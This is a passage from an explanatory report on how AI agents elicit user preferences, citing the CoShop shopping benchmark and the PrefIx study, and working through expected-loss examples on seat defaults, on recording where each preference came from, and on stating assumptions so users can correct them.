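Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item, based on something a real person bought or rated highly, but begins with only a few preferences. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper chooses one using only the preferences formed so far. The table shows how often the shopper chose the target.

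| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The stronger models had more difficulty uncovering the shopper's preferences than searching. When claude-sonnet-4.6 received all the preferences at the start, it succeeded 94.3% of the time, but it averaged 27.6% in the full test. For gpt-5.2, average success was 57.0% when questions alone could uncover every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. No model uncovered more than 54% of the shoppers' preferences in any of the three categories.

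The models mostly asked questions and showed examples, and none explained technical features without being asked. In a fifth of its questions, gpt-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, gpt-4.1-mini's average success rose from 36% to 46%.

Giving the models each shopper's past purchases did not help. For clothes, gpt-4.1-mini uncovered 37% of the shoppers' preferences with this history, compared with 54% without it. It may have relied on guesses from the history instead of helping the shopper, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

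The benchmark does not fully capture indecision, because each simulated shopper starts with a correct answer for every relevant feature, and the right kind of help reveals it. A real person who learns about tread depth might form different preferences depending on which boots she sees first. The rule for deciding which features need explanations is also questionable. It uses how often people bought items with a given feature, and it classified a book's author as a credence feature for every simulated reader, though most real readers could name an author they like. The drop from 57.0% to 27.7% therefore shows that gpt-5.2 does badly when questions are not enough, but not how often that happens with real shoppers.

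An agent needs to record "undecided" separately from "not known". Otherwise, it will keep asking a question that the user cannot answer.

### When a default is the better choice

Asking the user about everything is not a good alternative. A trip involves dozens of small choices where a mistake would inconvenience the user less than a question, and using an agent that asked about all of them would be more trouble than booking the trip oneself.

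Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, point out that too many requests for confirmation can frustrate users even when the agent completes the task correctly. They tested four models with simulated users who had different preferences about how an agent should behave, including how often it should ask for confirmation. Agents that took these preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on user experience on average, with gains ranging from 3.6% for Kimi K2 to 11.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Language models gave the scores, which correlated moderately to fairly strongly with human ratings. The study did not compare asking with using a default, so it supports defaults only indirectly. It does suggest that users differ in how often they want to be asked, and an agent will usually need a default for that too.

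A good default depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how common each preference is, so it may differ from the most common preference. Suppose 60% of users want a window seat and 40% want an aisle seat. Someone who wanted the window but gets the aisle misses the view, a loss of 2. Someone who wanted the aisle but gets the window may have trouble getting out, a loss of 10. The average loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if the agent books the aisle and 0.4 × 10 = 4 if it books the window. If the agent cannot ask, it should book the aisle, even though most users prefer the window. It should not then record that the user prefers the aisle, because it chose that seat to reduce the average loss and still does not know which one the user wants.

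### Keeping defaults visible

The agent should therefore store where each value came from. An entry of "aisle, 95%" could have several sources:

- the user said last month that she nearly always wants the aisle;
- she chose the aisle on 19 of her last 20 flights;
- 1,900 of 2,000 other users chose it;
- a designer typed in the number.

If the user now asks for a window seat, the agent's response should depend on where its estimate of her preference came from. If she stated the preference, the agent could ask whether it has changed. If the agent inferred it from 19 aisle seats, it could treat the one window seat as an exception. If the estimate came from other users, the agent should start to give her own choices more weight. It should abandon the designer's number fastest, because there was never any evidence for it.

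Storing the source also keeps the agent from mistaking its own default for evidence of what the user prefers. Suppose the agent books an aisle seat for the same user twenty times without asking, and she never complains. If it counts these bookings as her choices, it will conclude that she always chooses the aisle. An agent can also make this mistake when it summarises its notes and shortens "probably wants the aisle, not asked" to "wants the aisle".

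The agent can also state its assumption when it acts. Suppose it books an aisle seat and tells the user that it assumed she wanted one. Reading this message gives her a loss of 0.2. If the assumption is wrong, she notices 80% of the time and changes the seat, for a loss of 1. If she doesn't notice, she ends up in the wrong seat, for a loss of 10.

| What the agent does | Average loss if 95% want the aisle | Average loss if half want it |
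|---|---|---|
| Books the aisle without telling her | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Asks first | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Books the aisle and states the assumption | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| States the assumption, but she cannot change the seat | 0.70 | 5.20 |

Stating the default is better than asking or keeping quiet when the default is right. When it is wrong, stating it is somewhat worse than asking but avoids most of the loss. Stating the default also makes the user's silence informative. If half of users want an aisle seat and a user doesn't object after reading the message, the probability that she wants one rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If she didn't know the agent had guessed, her silence would be no evidence of what she wants.

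The last row shows that stating an assumption protects the user only if she can still correct it. An agent that must rely on a default should therefore look for a reversible way to act on it, such as choosing a fare that allows changes or holding the seat for a day before paying. If the only available ticket is final, the agent should ask the user before booking.
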